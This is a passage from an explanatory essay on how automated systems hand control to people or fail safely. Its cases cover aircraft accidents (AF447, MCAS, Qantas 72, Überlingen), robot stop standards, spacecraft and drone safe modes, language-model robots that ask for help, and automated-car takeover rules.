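Until an aircraft lands, the crew or the computers have to keep it within fairly narrow limits. The angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air is called the angle of attack. If it becomes too large, the smooth flow breaks up and the wings lose much of their lift, which is called a stall. An Airbus A330 cruising normally is only about 1.5 degrees, or 40 knots (74 km/h), from setting off its stall warning, according to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigators' account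 of how Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic.

### Why an autopilot disconnects

An A330 calculates its airspeed from air pressure, which it measures partly with Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes on the outside of the aircraft. Its computers compare the speeds from three separate sets of sensors and reject one that differs too much from the other two. If the remaining two also disagree, the computers cannot identify the correct one, so the autopilot disconnects with a loud alarm and the pilots have to fly by hand.

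The same disagreement also changes how the aircraft responds to the pilots. On an A330, computers convert the movements of a small stick into movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail, following a set of rules called a control law. The computers use simpler laws when they lose data they need:

| Control law | Pulling or pushing the stick | Protection against a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Sets how sharply the aircraft pulls up or noses over | Computers prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back |
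| Alternate | Works in the same way | A warning only |
| Direct | Moves the control surfaces directly | A warning only |

In alternate law, the aircraft is what Stolte and colleagues call fail-degraded, since it keeps flying with fewer functions. But the pilots get control because the speed readings are unreliable, and then have to fly with those same readings.

### Air France 447

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Shortly after 2:00 UTC the next morning, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in charge. The one at the controls had 2,936 flying hours and the other had 6,547. They were at 35,000 feet in cloud and had warned the cabin crew to expect some turbulence.

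At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust control did too. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The pilot flying said "I have the controls", corrected a roll to the right and pulled the nose up. The stall warning sounded briefly twice. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other pilot said that they had lost the speeds.

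The nose rose to 11 degrees and the aircraft climbed. The second pilot read out warning messages in no clear order, then noticed the climb and several times asked the pilot flying to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, and by 2:10:49 the angle of attack was back below 5 degrees. But the aircraft was still climbing and had lost a lot of speed.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning sounded again and continued for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling back, although a pilot has to lower the nose to get out of a stall. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall with its nose still up. At 2:11:37 the second pilot took control, but the first took it back almost immediately without saying so.

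The captain returned at 2:11:42. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, dropping 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack over 40 degrees. Within seconds, the speed readings became invalid and the stall warning stopped. At 2:12:02 the pilot flying said he had no more displays, and his colleague said they had no valid indications. About 15 seconds later the pilot flying pushed the nose down, and the warning started again.

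The crew never got the angle of attack below 35 degrees. At about 2:13:47, both copilots were moving their sticks at the same time. The aircraft hit the sea intact at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board. It was falling at about 200 km/h, with its engines running fast and its nose 16 degrees up. The autopilot had disconnected 4 minutes and 23 seconds earlier.

### What the crew did and what the cockpit showed

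The climb that led to the stall came mainly from the pilot's inputs. The turbulence was light, and when BEA simulated the first 50 seconds, it found that if he had not touched the stick, the aircraft would have slowly rolled to one side but its height would have changed little. BEA also lists the crew's failure to connect the lost airspeed readings with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, their late and weak correction of the climb, and their failure to ever recognise the stall.

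Why he pulled up is less certain. BEA notes that pilots see flying too fast as a serious danger, partly because they are taught about hazards that modern airliners have largely overcome. He may have raised the nose to avoid overspeed, but recordings can't confirm what he was thinking.

The cockpit displays made the stall harder to recognise. The angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work properly, so the computers treated their readings as invalid whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. This rule prevents false stall warnings, but flight 447 stalled so deeply that its measured speeds fell below the limit in flight, which silenced the warning just as the stall became extreme. When the pilot then correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning returned. A pilot relying on the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

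However, the warning was not always backwards, since two of the ten warnings after 2:11:45 coincided with the pilot pulling the nose up. The 60-knot rule also doesn't explain why he ignored the warning during the 54 seconds when it was continuous and correct. The two short warnings at the start may have made it less believable. They should have lasted longer, but the iced probes made the airspeed readings much too low, which raised the angle needed to trigger the warning.

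Other displays also gave poor guidance. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows pilots which way to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times. Air France's procedures were to follow the bars or switch them off, but this crew did neither consistently. The bars returned in a mode based on the rate of climb or descent, so during the climb they could have guided the pilot to keep climbing. No display showed the angle of attack itself. As the pilot kept pulling back, the horizontal tail automatically moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there.

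The displays still gave the crew useful information. The left-hand speed was correct again after 29 seconds, and all three speeds agreed soon after the long stall warning began. The altimeter showed a rapid descent. To use these readings, the crew had to trust instruments that had just failed and work out which failures were over.

### Thirteen other flights

BEA studied 13 other flights in which an A330 or its sister model, the A340, lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on all 13, and the stall warning sounded on nine. All the aircraft stayed within safe limits, and apart from some deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

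The handover usually worked because these crews needed to do very little. Most kept the aircraft in its cruising attitude or descended a little. BEA found no sign that any of them had carried out even the steps they were supposed to know by heart, and four crews had not identified the problem as unreliable airspeed.

This record could have made the design look safer than it was, because no crew in it had reacted badly enough to crash. The crew of one earlier flight, which BEA discusses separately because it had no crew report, came closer to doing so. In 2003, both pilots of a Brazilian A330 with iced probes moved their sticks as far as they would go, sometimes at the same time, and repeatedly set off the stall warning, but the aircraft's altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

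The procedure called for a set nose angle and engine thrust, both of which the aircraft could measure without its Pitot probes. A computer could in principle have held these settings until the ice cleared, which usually takes a minute or two, and kept flying in a reduced mode instead of handing over to a startled crew. But designers would have to be careful about when to return to normal operation, because the same ice can block several sensors and make their wrong readings agree. On two of the 13 flights, the crew switched the autopilot back on when two speeds agreed but were both wrong.

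### An autopilot that hid the problem

Flight 447's autopilot disconnected within about a second of the first false reading. In 1985, China Airlines flight 006's autopilot stayed on for more than three and a half minutes while the aircraft became harder to control. Norman used this accident to argue for better feedback, and the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) records how the feedback failed.

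The Boeing 747 was at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine did not speed up with the other three. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, the vertical control surface on the tail, but the autopilot could not use the rudder in cruise. It could only bank the aircraft to the left, which also turned the pilots' control wheels left.

Eighty seconds after the imbalance began, the wheel was about 7 degrees to the left. The engine then stopped producing thrust, the aircraft slowed, and the wheel kept turning. A minute later it reached 22.9 degrees, the most the autopilot could apply. The aircraft was still nearly level, but the autopilot could not correct the imbalance any further.

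The aircraft began rolling to the right and was banked 23 degrees after fifty seconds. Seventeen seconds later, the captain, who had been watching the airspeed fall, disconnected the autopilot because he wanted to lower the nose faster. By then the bank had reached 64 degrees. He had not applied any rudder, and disconnecting the autopilot removed its leftward correction.

The aircraft rolled over and dived into cloud, with its nose pointing as much as 69 degrees below the horizon. The captain and first officer saw their attitude displays spin and believed the instruments had failed, but the NTSB found no evidence of a failure and concluded that the crew had most likely become disoriented. The captain regained control at 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud and he could see the horizon. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

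Unlike a driver with a few seconds to avoid a crash, this crew had enough time to act, according to the NTSB. It notes that crews on two earlier flights had lost thrust on the same engine and continued safely. The second step in the time condition, alerting the person, failed. The early signs were the falling airspeed, which the captain noticed, and the turning wheel, which he was not holding and did not habitually check. Later his attitude display showed the bank, but he was looking at the airspeed indicator next to it.

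The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause. It listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. That criticism is fair, since his training manual had told him to trim the rudder and disconnect the autopilot after losing an engine. The NTSB also wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, but it made no recommendations. An alarm when the control wheel neared its limit would have given the captain more than a minute's warning.

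### The pilots that Boeing assumed

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the automation took control from the pilots. Software called MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down if the angle of attack seemed too high. It was active only when pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, and Boeing meant it for manoeuvres that passengers would hardly ever experience.

On 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, faulty angle-of-attack readings activated MCAS soon after take-off on Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. MCAS pushed the nose down. If a pilot countered this with the switches on the control wheel, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died. The safety issues listed in FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft, include MCAS's reliance on one angle-of-attack sensor, its repeated commands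 and how far it could move the tail.

Boeing's safety analysis of mistaken MCAS activation assumed that pilots would readily notice the movement, pull back on the controls and trim the tail back to where it had been. If that was not enough, they would follow a procedure they knew by heart and switch off the electric motor that moved the tail. Boeing assumed that none of this would take exceptional skill or strength. It therefore rated the failure as much less serious than one that could destroy the aircraft, which helped to justify relying on a single sensor.

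NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined this reasoning after the two crashes. Boeing's test pilots had experienced the unwanted tail movement in a simulator, but without the other effects of a faulty sensor. In the accidents, the control column shook to warn of a stall, the speed and altitude displays disagreed, and several alerts came on before MCAS activated. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that FAA guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without giving clear directions on how to account for several alerts at once.

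NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the two crews had not responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected. The Lion Air captain countered the software more than 20 times and kept the aircraft flying, but never switched off the motor. He then gave control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The Ethiopian crew switched the motor off, but by then they were flying too fast to turn the backup hand wheel. So they switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

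The speed of the pilots' response also mattered. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to the unwanted movement in about four seconds. According to a 2020 congressional investigation, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator years earlier and had judged the result catastrophic.

As with the iced probes and the failed engine, another crew had already coped with the same fault. The day before Lion Air 610 crashed, different pilots flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor, and an off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit. They switched off the motor and reached their destination. A capable crew could therefore save the aircraft, but the safety analysis had assumed that crews normally would. Process engineers usually assume that an operator will fail one time in ten, even when an alarm clearly shows what is wrong.

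The redesigned software compares two sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and cannot move the tail further than a pilot can counter by pulling back on the control column. The design no longer depends on every crew quickly diagnosing the fault.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330 like flight 447, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began sending false readings. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received stall and overspeed warnings, which could not both be right. Two minutes later, the nose suddenly dropped without any input from the pilots.

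The flight computers were programmed to ignore a brief false reading of the angle of attack by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds before accepting new data. The faulty unit happened to send a second false reading just as this period ended, so the computers accepted it. They calculated that the aircraft was about to stall and pushed the nose down to prevent it.

The captain pulled back on his stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first because in normal law the stall protection overrides the pilot. The false command lasted less than two seconds, and then the aircraft responded. It had dropped 650 feet. A second, smaller dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, many when they hit the ceiling. The pilots flew by hand to the nearest suitable airport, Learmonth, and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive.

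The crew reacted quickly and well, but circumstances also helped them. They were high enough to lose 650 feet without danger. In clear daylight, they could check the aircraft's attitude against the horizon, which the crews of flights 447 and 006 could not do in cloud. The other two air-data units still worked, and the false commands ended before the captain had to find out what was causing them.

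After the second dive, flight 72's computers also switched to alternate law. On flight 447, this switch removed the protection that could have prevented the stall, but on flight 72 that protection was causing the dives, and losing it prevented a third. A reduced mode that gives the pilot more authority can therefore be safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the pilot or the computer has better information.

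### When a controller and a machine disagree

Computers are most useful in emergencies that leave people very little time. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks other aircraft by their radio signals. If two aircraft are likely to come dangerously close within about half a minute, their systems coordinate so that one crew hears an order to climb and the other an order to descend. The pilots normally carry out the order by hand, though on some newer aircraft the autopilot can do it.

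On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled part of his conflict warning system and disrupted the telephone lines, and controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him.

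The controller noticed that the aircraft were on a collision course less than a minute before they collided, and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction, while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board.

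Either instruction could have prevented the collision if both crews had acted on the same plan. The controller did not know what TCAS had ordered, and TCAS did not take his instruction into account. German investigators found that the rules on which instruction to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. A similar conflict had nearly caused two Japanese airliners to collide the year before.

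International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it, and require controllers to stop giving instructions to an aircraft that reports a TCAS order. This is sensible because the two aircraft's TCAS units coordinate with each other and react faster than a controller can. Later TCAS software is also better at reversing its orders if one aircraft goes the wrong way. The Überlingen collision shows that adding a second safeguard can create a new danger if nobody has settled which one takes priority.

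### Pulling up at the last moment

TCAS works only if a conscious pilot follows its instructions, but fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns because blood drains from the brain. They may also fly into the ground because they are disoriented or concentrating on a target. An alarm does not help an unconscious pilot and is little use to a disoriented one.

In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with Auto GCAS, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot.

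The difficult part was deciding when Auto GCAS should act. Fighter pilots deliberately fly low and dive towards the ground, so a system that acted early would interrupt them constantly, and they would switch it off. Auto GCAS therefore waits until it has only about a second and a half left to avoid the ground, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Its designers put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing a collision third. Automatic train protection also leaves the driver alone until the train is near the limit of its braking distance.

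According to published counts from the early 2020s, the system had saved about a dozen F-16s and their pilots. In 2016, a student pilot fainted in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft dived faster than sound while his instructor shouted at him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft up, and the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre. He could hardly have survived without it. Other saves are less clear-cut because a conscious pilot might have reacted in the last second, but the system acts so late that this is unlikely.

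The system works only as well as its map, its navigation data and the aircraft's controls. When a pilot remains unconscious after the pull-up, it can pull up again if the aircraft heads for the ground, but it cannot land.

### Landing without a pilot

Emergency autoland takes over the rest of the flight. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, developed the first such system to be approved, which the FAA certified for a single-engine Piper in 2020. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. The system chooses an airport based on distance, fuel, weather and runway length. It flies there, reports its actions to air traffic control by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

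The automatic landing system's first reported use in a real emergency came in December 2025. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and the system activated and landed it near Denver. A synthetic voice told controllers that the pilot was incapacitated, but according to the operator, both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. They could have switched the system off but chose to leave it on because they did not know how the situation might develop.

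One landing is too little evidence to estimate the system's reliability, but it showed that the equipment could complete the whole procedure outside a test. The computer could not directly detect the pilots' condition, and it wrongly inferred from the cabin pressure that they were incapacitated. The mistake did little harm here because the pilots could cancel the landing and the controllers could clear the runway either way.

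### What the successful takeovers have in common

| System | What sets it off | What it does | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Another aircraft likely to come dangerously close within about half a minute | Orders a climb or descent | TCAS over the controller, though the pilot normally flies the manoeuvre |
| Auto GCAS | The last chance to avoid the ground | Levels the wings and pulls up | The pilot, who can override it |
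| Emergency autoland | A button, or signs that the pilot cannot fly | Flies to an airport and lands | The pilot, who can switch it off |
| MCAS, original version | A high angle of attack from one sensor | Pushes the nose down, repeatedly if necessary | Unclear in practice, because it acted again after the pilot corrected it |

TCAS, Auto GCAS and emergency autoland each respond to a narrowly defined danger in which waiting for a person's decision would probably be worse. Their makers worked hard to keep false activations rare, since pilots soon stop trusting or using a system that interrupts them for no reason. The rules for overriding them have been clear at least since Überlingen. TCAS and Auto GCAS need only a simple manoeuvre that is almost always safe when they trigger it. An autoland is far more complicated, but the system can take many minutes to complete it, and a passenger who can't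 fly has no better option.

The first version of MCAS also used a simple manoeuvre, pushing the nose down, but one faulty sensor could trigger it, and a false reading shortly after take-off made the manoeuvre dangerous. Its designers relied on the pilots to recognise the mistake and stop it, but the crew had to work out what was happening among several alarms before they could take back control for good.

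## What do robots do when they cannot safely go on?

A factory robot, unlike an airliner, can usually stop within a second. It mainly endangers people within its reach, so engineers began by keeping people away from moving robots.

On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to help retrieve parts. A one-ton robot normally did the job, but workers thought it was going too slowly, according to Schneier and Ottenheimer's *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023). The robot's arm hit him in the head and killed him. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for 30 minutes, according to Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023).

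A jury ordered the manufacturer to pay his family $10 million. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* reports that the family claimed the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. If so, it could not detect a person in its way, stop, or call for help.

### Fences and interlocks

The usual protection is a fence with an interlocked gate. Opening the gate trips a switch that stops the robot. Like a railway track circuit, the switch normally fails safe, so a cut wire also stops the robot. Where workers often have to load parts, a row of light beams can replace the gate.

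In 1981 a robot killed Kenji Urada at a Kawasaki plant in Japan after he went to deal with a malfunction. Press reports at the time said that opening the gate would have triggered an interlock that cut the power, but that he had climbed over the fence instead and then brushed against the start switch.

Closing the gate in a robot's fence should not restart the robot, since someone may still be inside. A restart interlock keeps the robot still until a person presses a reset button outside the fence, preferably where they can see the whole area. Before maintenance, workers should lock the power switch off with their own padlocks so that a colleague cannot turn the robot on while they are inside.

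### Three ways to stop

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories:

| Category | What the machine does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | The arm may leave its planned path, and a load may fall |
| 1 | Brakes under control, then cuts power | The controls must work until the arm has stopped |
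| 2 | Brakes under control and keeps the power on | A control fault could move the arm again |

An emergency stop button has to trigger a category 0 or category 1 stop. Category 0 depends least on the electronics, but the motors can't help slow the arm. Category 1 usually stops a fast, heavy arm more smoothly.

Most electric robots have joint brakes that, like a train's automatic brake, come on when the power fails. These brakes hold the arm up but don't secure the load in its gripper. An electromagnet drops a steel plate as soon as it loses current, and a suction cup loses its grip soon after the pump stops. Designers can avoid this by using a gripper that a spring holds closed. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, warns in its technical manual that a burst line in a hydraulic robot can release the pressure that holds the arm up and drop it on a worker.

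Cutting power can also trap someone. If the arm has pinned a worker against a machine, the brakes lock the arm in place, and rescuers cannot drive it away without turning the power back on. Manufacturers therefore provide ways to move a robot without power, such as a lever that releases a brake. But if that brake was holding the arm up, releasing it can drop the arm on the person underneath.

In a category 2 stop, the motors hold the arm in position while sensors check that it stays there. If the arm moves, the safety system cuts the power. The robot can resume quickly once a person in its way has left, so this stop is useful where people come and go often. The monitoring must meet reliability requirements comparable to the safety integrity levels of industrial plants.

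### Working without a fence

Since the late 2000s, manufacturers have sold "collaborative robots", relatively light arms meant to work beside people. ISO (2025), the international standards body, avoids the term in the latest edition of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. It argues that only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece and task, can be collaborative. This is sensible, because an otherwise harmless weak arm becomes dangerous when it holds a knife.

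One way to make an application safe is to limit the robot's power and force so that it can touch people without injuring them. The limits depend on whether the contact is a brief bump, after which the person can move away, or traps part of the body. A 2016 specification allowed a force of 140 newtons on a trapped hand, roughly the weight of 14 kg, and twice that in a bump. ISO has now built most of that specification into the standard and, for the weaker of two new classes of robot, added a test of the greatest force an arm can exert.

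The other main approach is to track the person and stop the robot before they can touch. The robot has to begin stopping when the distance between them falls to:

person's travel + robot's travel before braking + robot's braking distance + allowances for error

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while its arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop.

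| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel before braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's braking distance | 1 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 |
| Allowances for error | Assumed | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1.09 |

The allowances cover errors in measuring where the person and the robot are, and how far a hand may reach before the sensors detect it.

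More than half of the distance comes from the person walking before the robot stops, so a shorter stopping time reduces both how far the person walks and how far the robot moves. If the arm has already slowed to 0.25 metres per second and brakes equally hard, the total falls to about 0.51 metres. A robot can therefore slow down as someone approaches and stop only if they come closer, which interrupts the work less often.

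This is the same time condition as for a handover, but without the human steps, because the person does not have to notice or do anything. It still depends on an assumption about how fast the person moves. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres in the same 0.4 seconds, more than the whole separation distance.

### Injuries during repairs and restarts

Layne found 41 robot-related deaths in US workplaces from 1992 to 2017. In 32 of them, the robot struck the person while moving under its own power. Maintenance appears in the records of 24 cases, with details of the work in 17. Twelve of those 17 people were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault, jobs people do because a robot cannot carry on by itself.

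Some of the investigations Layne summarises show how this happens. One worker was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it started again and crushed them. Another was on top of a robot, looking for tools left there after maintenance, when the moulding machine began its next cycle. A robotic platform struck a third person after something accidentally triggered a light sensor. A stopped robot may be waiting for a signal that a person can trigger by clearing a blockage or wiping a sensor. Stopping is therefore safe only if the robot cannot start again until everyone has left the area.

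Korean records show a similar pattern. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019. Of these, 43% happened during maintenance and 46% during normal operation, but the typical accidents during operation also involved something abnormal, such as someone removing foreign material without properly stopping the robot.

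Lee and colleagues classify the direct cause of 237 accidents as unsafe behaviour and want risk assessments to consider workers' personal traits. The Kemeny Commission's objection to "operator error" at Three Mile Island also applies here. Workers may reach into a running machine because it jams every hour and a proper stop and restart takes ten minutes. In that case, fixing the jams or making restarts quicker would probably help more than assessing workers' traits.

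The kind of non-fatal injury depends on the type of robot. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* found 77 accidents in US severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. In the 54 accidents with stationary robots, people mostly lost fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while in the 23 with mobile robots they mainly broke bones in the legs and feet.

The largest set of records is the 1,076 injury claims that Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) identified for *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*. Annual claims fell by 51%, and those in manufacturing fell from 68 to 23. The researchers suggest that better safety standards contributed, which is plausible, particularly as robots were becoming more common. But they did not compare the claims with the number of robots or the hours people worked near them. Manufacturing employment in Ohio also fell, and the data end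 in 2020, when the pandemic closed many factories.

Suresh and colleagues classify 76% of the claims as collaborative, but they counted tasks such as welding and assembly as collaborative, and their data begin years before the newer, fenceless robots were widely sold. The figure therefore does not show that these robots cause most injuries. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, for example from lifting parts, and in at least 202 cases the robot had no power. In 55% of claims, the reviewers could not tell from the records whether the robot was behind a fence.

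### A spacecraft ten days from Pluto

Workers can walk up to a stopped factory robot and repair it, but engineers can reach a spacecraft only by radio, so they build in a safe mode. When the onboard computer detects a serious problem, it stops the scientific work, keeps the power, temperature and antenna under control, and waits for instructions from Earth. This works well during a long cruise because a coasting spacecraft stays on course by itself and has almost nothing to hit.

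On 4 July 2015, ten days before the first flyby of Pluto, controllers lost contact with NASA's New Horizons probe from 1:54 to 3:15 p.m. Eastern time, SpaceNews reported. The main computer had been compressing scientific data while receiving a large set of commands, and it could not handle both. The spacecraft switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode and signalled for help, according to *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015).

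NASA found a timing flaw in the commands its team had sent, but no hardware or software fault. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, so engineers waited about nine hours to see the effect of any command. They had the spacecraft ready for science again by 7 July. I-Connect007's *NASA's New Horizons on Track for Pluto Flyby*, a repost of the agency's statement, puts the loss at 30 observations, less than 1% of those planned for the period around the flyby.

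The same pause on 14 July would have been safe for the spacecraft, but the mission could have lost most of its results. New Horizons was passing Pluto at about 14 kilometres per second and could not turn back. For the days around the flyby, the team had therefore programmed it to respond to faults by trying to recover by itself and rejoin the planned sequence, instead of waiting for Earth.

### When a drone loses its radio link

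A drone that loses contact with its pilot has far less time than a coasting spacecraft, because its battery may last only half an hour. Many small drones can hover, land where they are, or return to the take-off point. Pilots usually choose one of these before the flight, since they can't change the setting once the link has failed.

Each choice can be dangerous in the wrong place. A returning drone typically climbs to a preset height and flies straight back, so it may hit a taller building or crane. If the pilot took off from a boat, the take-off point may now be open water. Landing at once could bring the drone down on a road or a crowd. Hovering gives the link time to recover but uses up the battery the drone needs to get home. Sensors that detect obstacles reduce some of these risks, but they can miss thin wires or fail in the dark.

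Larger drones follow similar routines. In April 2006, a US border patrol Predator B was flying over Arizona when its pilot's console locked up and he switched to a second one. A lever on that console was set to cut off the fuel, so the engine stopped. According to US accident investigators, the pilot saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why. He shut down the ground equipment to trigger the lost-link routine, in which the drone would climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course until someone restored contact. The drone could not climb without engine power and crashed near Nogales, but nobody was hurt.

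The routine was designed for a working aircraft that had lost its radio link. The pilot treated it as a general safe state, and by cutting the link he also lost his chance to find the lever and restart the engine.

### Robots that ask when they are unsure

A lost radio link is easy to detect, but a robot can also be about to do the wrong thing when all its equipment works. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a metal bowl and a plastic one. A large language model that plans the robot's actions can produce a confident plan for either bowl.

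*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot that plans with a language model should ask a person for help. The language model proposes several next actions and gives each a probability. KnowNo discards the unlikely ones. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The hard part is deciding how unlikely an action must be before the robot discards it, because a model's probabilities can be badly wrong. KnowNo sets this threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses examples whose right answers are known. For instance, a developer who wants the right action to survive at least 90% of the time could proceed as follows:

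1. Collect 99 typical situations and have people mark the right action in each.
2. Record the probability that the model gives to each right action.
3. Rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th as the threshold.

If the 90th probability is 0.2, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.5 and the metal one 0.4, the robot keeps both and asks. It goes ahead if the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.95, because no other action can then reach 0.2.

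The guarantee requires a new situation to be of the same kind as the 99 examples. The probability the model gives the right action is then equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the top 90, which puts it at or above the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but a poor model leaves more actions on the list, so the robot has to ask more often.

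The developer controls how often the robot asks for help by setting the target. For a 95% target, the threshold would be the 95th probability on the list. If that were 0.04, many more actions would pass the threshold and the robot would interrupt people more often. The method does not determine which target to choose, because that depends on how much the questions burden people and how much harm mistakes do.

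The guarantee also holds only on average. A robot could be right in nearly all its easy tasks and wrong in half of its rare, dangerous ones and still meet a 90% target. It acts without asking when only one action is left on its list, and that action can be wrong. The guarantee also depends on the person answering correctly. The 99 examples may be a poor guide if the robot moves to a different kitchen or its owner's habits change.

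In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025) address this last problem by using a person's interventions to update the robot's measure of uncertainty while it works. In tests that included a real robot arm, when the person changed how they wanted the task done, the robot's uncertainty rose and it asked for help more often than robots using the comparison methods, so it learned the new behaviour faster.

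Newer robots often use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements rather than a short list of actions for a person to choose from. In *SAFE* (2025), Gu, Ju and colleagues trained a detector on such a model's internal signals to estimate whether the robot was failing, and used conformal prediction to decide when to raise an alarm. They tested the detector with several models, in simulation and on real robots, including on tasks it had not been trained on. It balanced accuracy and early warning better than the other detectors they tried.

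An early alarm gives the robot time to stop, go back a step or ask for help, but the right choice depends on what it is doing. If it is holding a pan of hot oil, cutting the power could make it drop the pan, but if it stops with its motors and gripper powered, it can keep holding the pan while it waits for an answer.

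## What happens when an automated car reaches its limits?

An automated car cannot always stop safely and wait for an answer, as a robot holding a pan of hot oil can, because it may be in fast traffic. Carmakers have three ways to deal with a danger that the automation cannot handle. They can require the driver to watch the road constantly and step in, let the driver look away but require a response to a takeover request, or build a car that reaches a minimal risk condition by itself.

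### Who steps in at each level

SAE's levels of driving automation run from 0 to 5. From level 2 upwards, they differ mainly in what they expect of the person:

| Level | What the person does | What happens at the system's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Watches the road while the car steers and controls its speed | The driver has to notice and act, perhaps without a warning |
| 3 | May look away, but must stay ready to drive | The car issues a takeover request |
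| 4 | Need not be ready to drive, within a limited area or set of conditions | The car stops safely by itself |
| 5 | Need not be ready to drive anywhere | The car stops safely by itself |

The Star's *UN* (2024) explains that at level 3 the person is no longer driving, but must take over when the system signals them to. The levels describe the role the manufacturer gives the person, not how well the car drives, so a level 2 car may cope with a city street that a level 3 car built only for motorways could not handle.

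### Ten seconds, then a stop

UN Regulation 157 covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway. The original 2021 version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

When the system approaches a limit, such as the end of the motorway, it warns the driver to take over. UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the rule, requires the car to then shut off films and other entertainment on its own screens. The warning must become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver has not responded 10 seconds after the warning began, the car starts braking to a halt with its hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

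At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in those 10 seconds and another 160 metres while braking. If its sensors detect a broken-down lorry 200 metres ahead, it therefore has to brake without waiting for the driver. The takeover request is for limits that the car can predict. Even then, some drivers in the takeover experiments needed more than 20 seconds, so the automatic stop has to protect slow drivers as well as unconscious ones.

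### The wider UN rules

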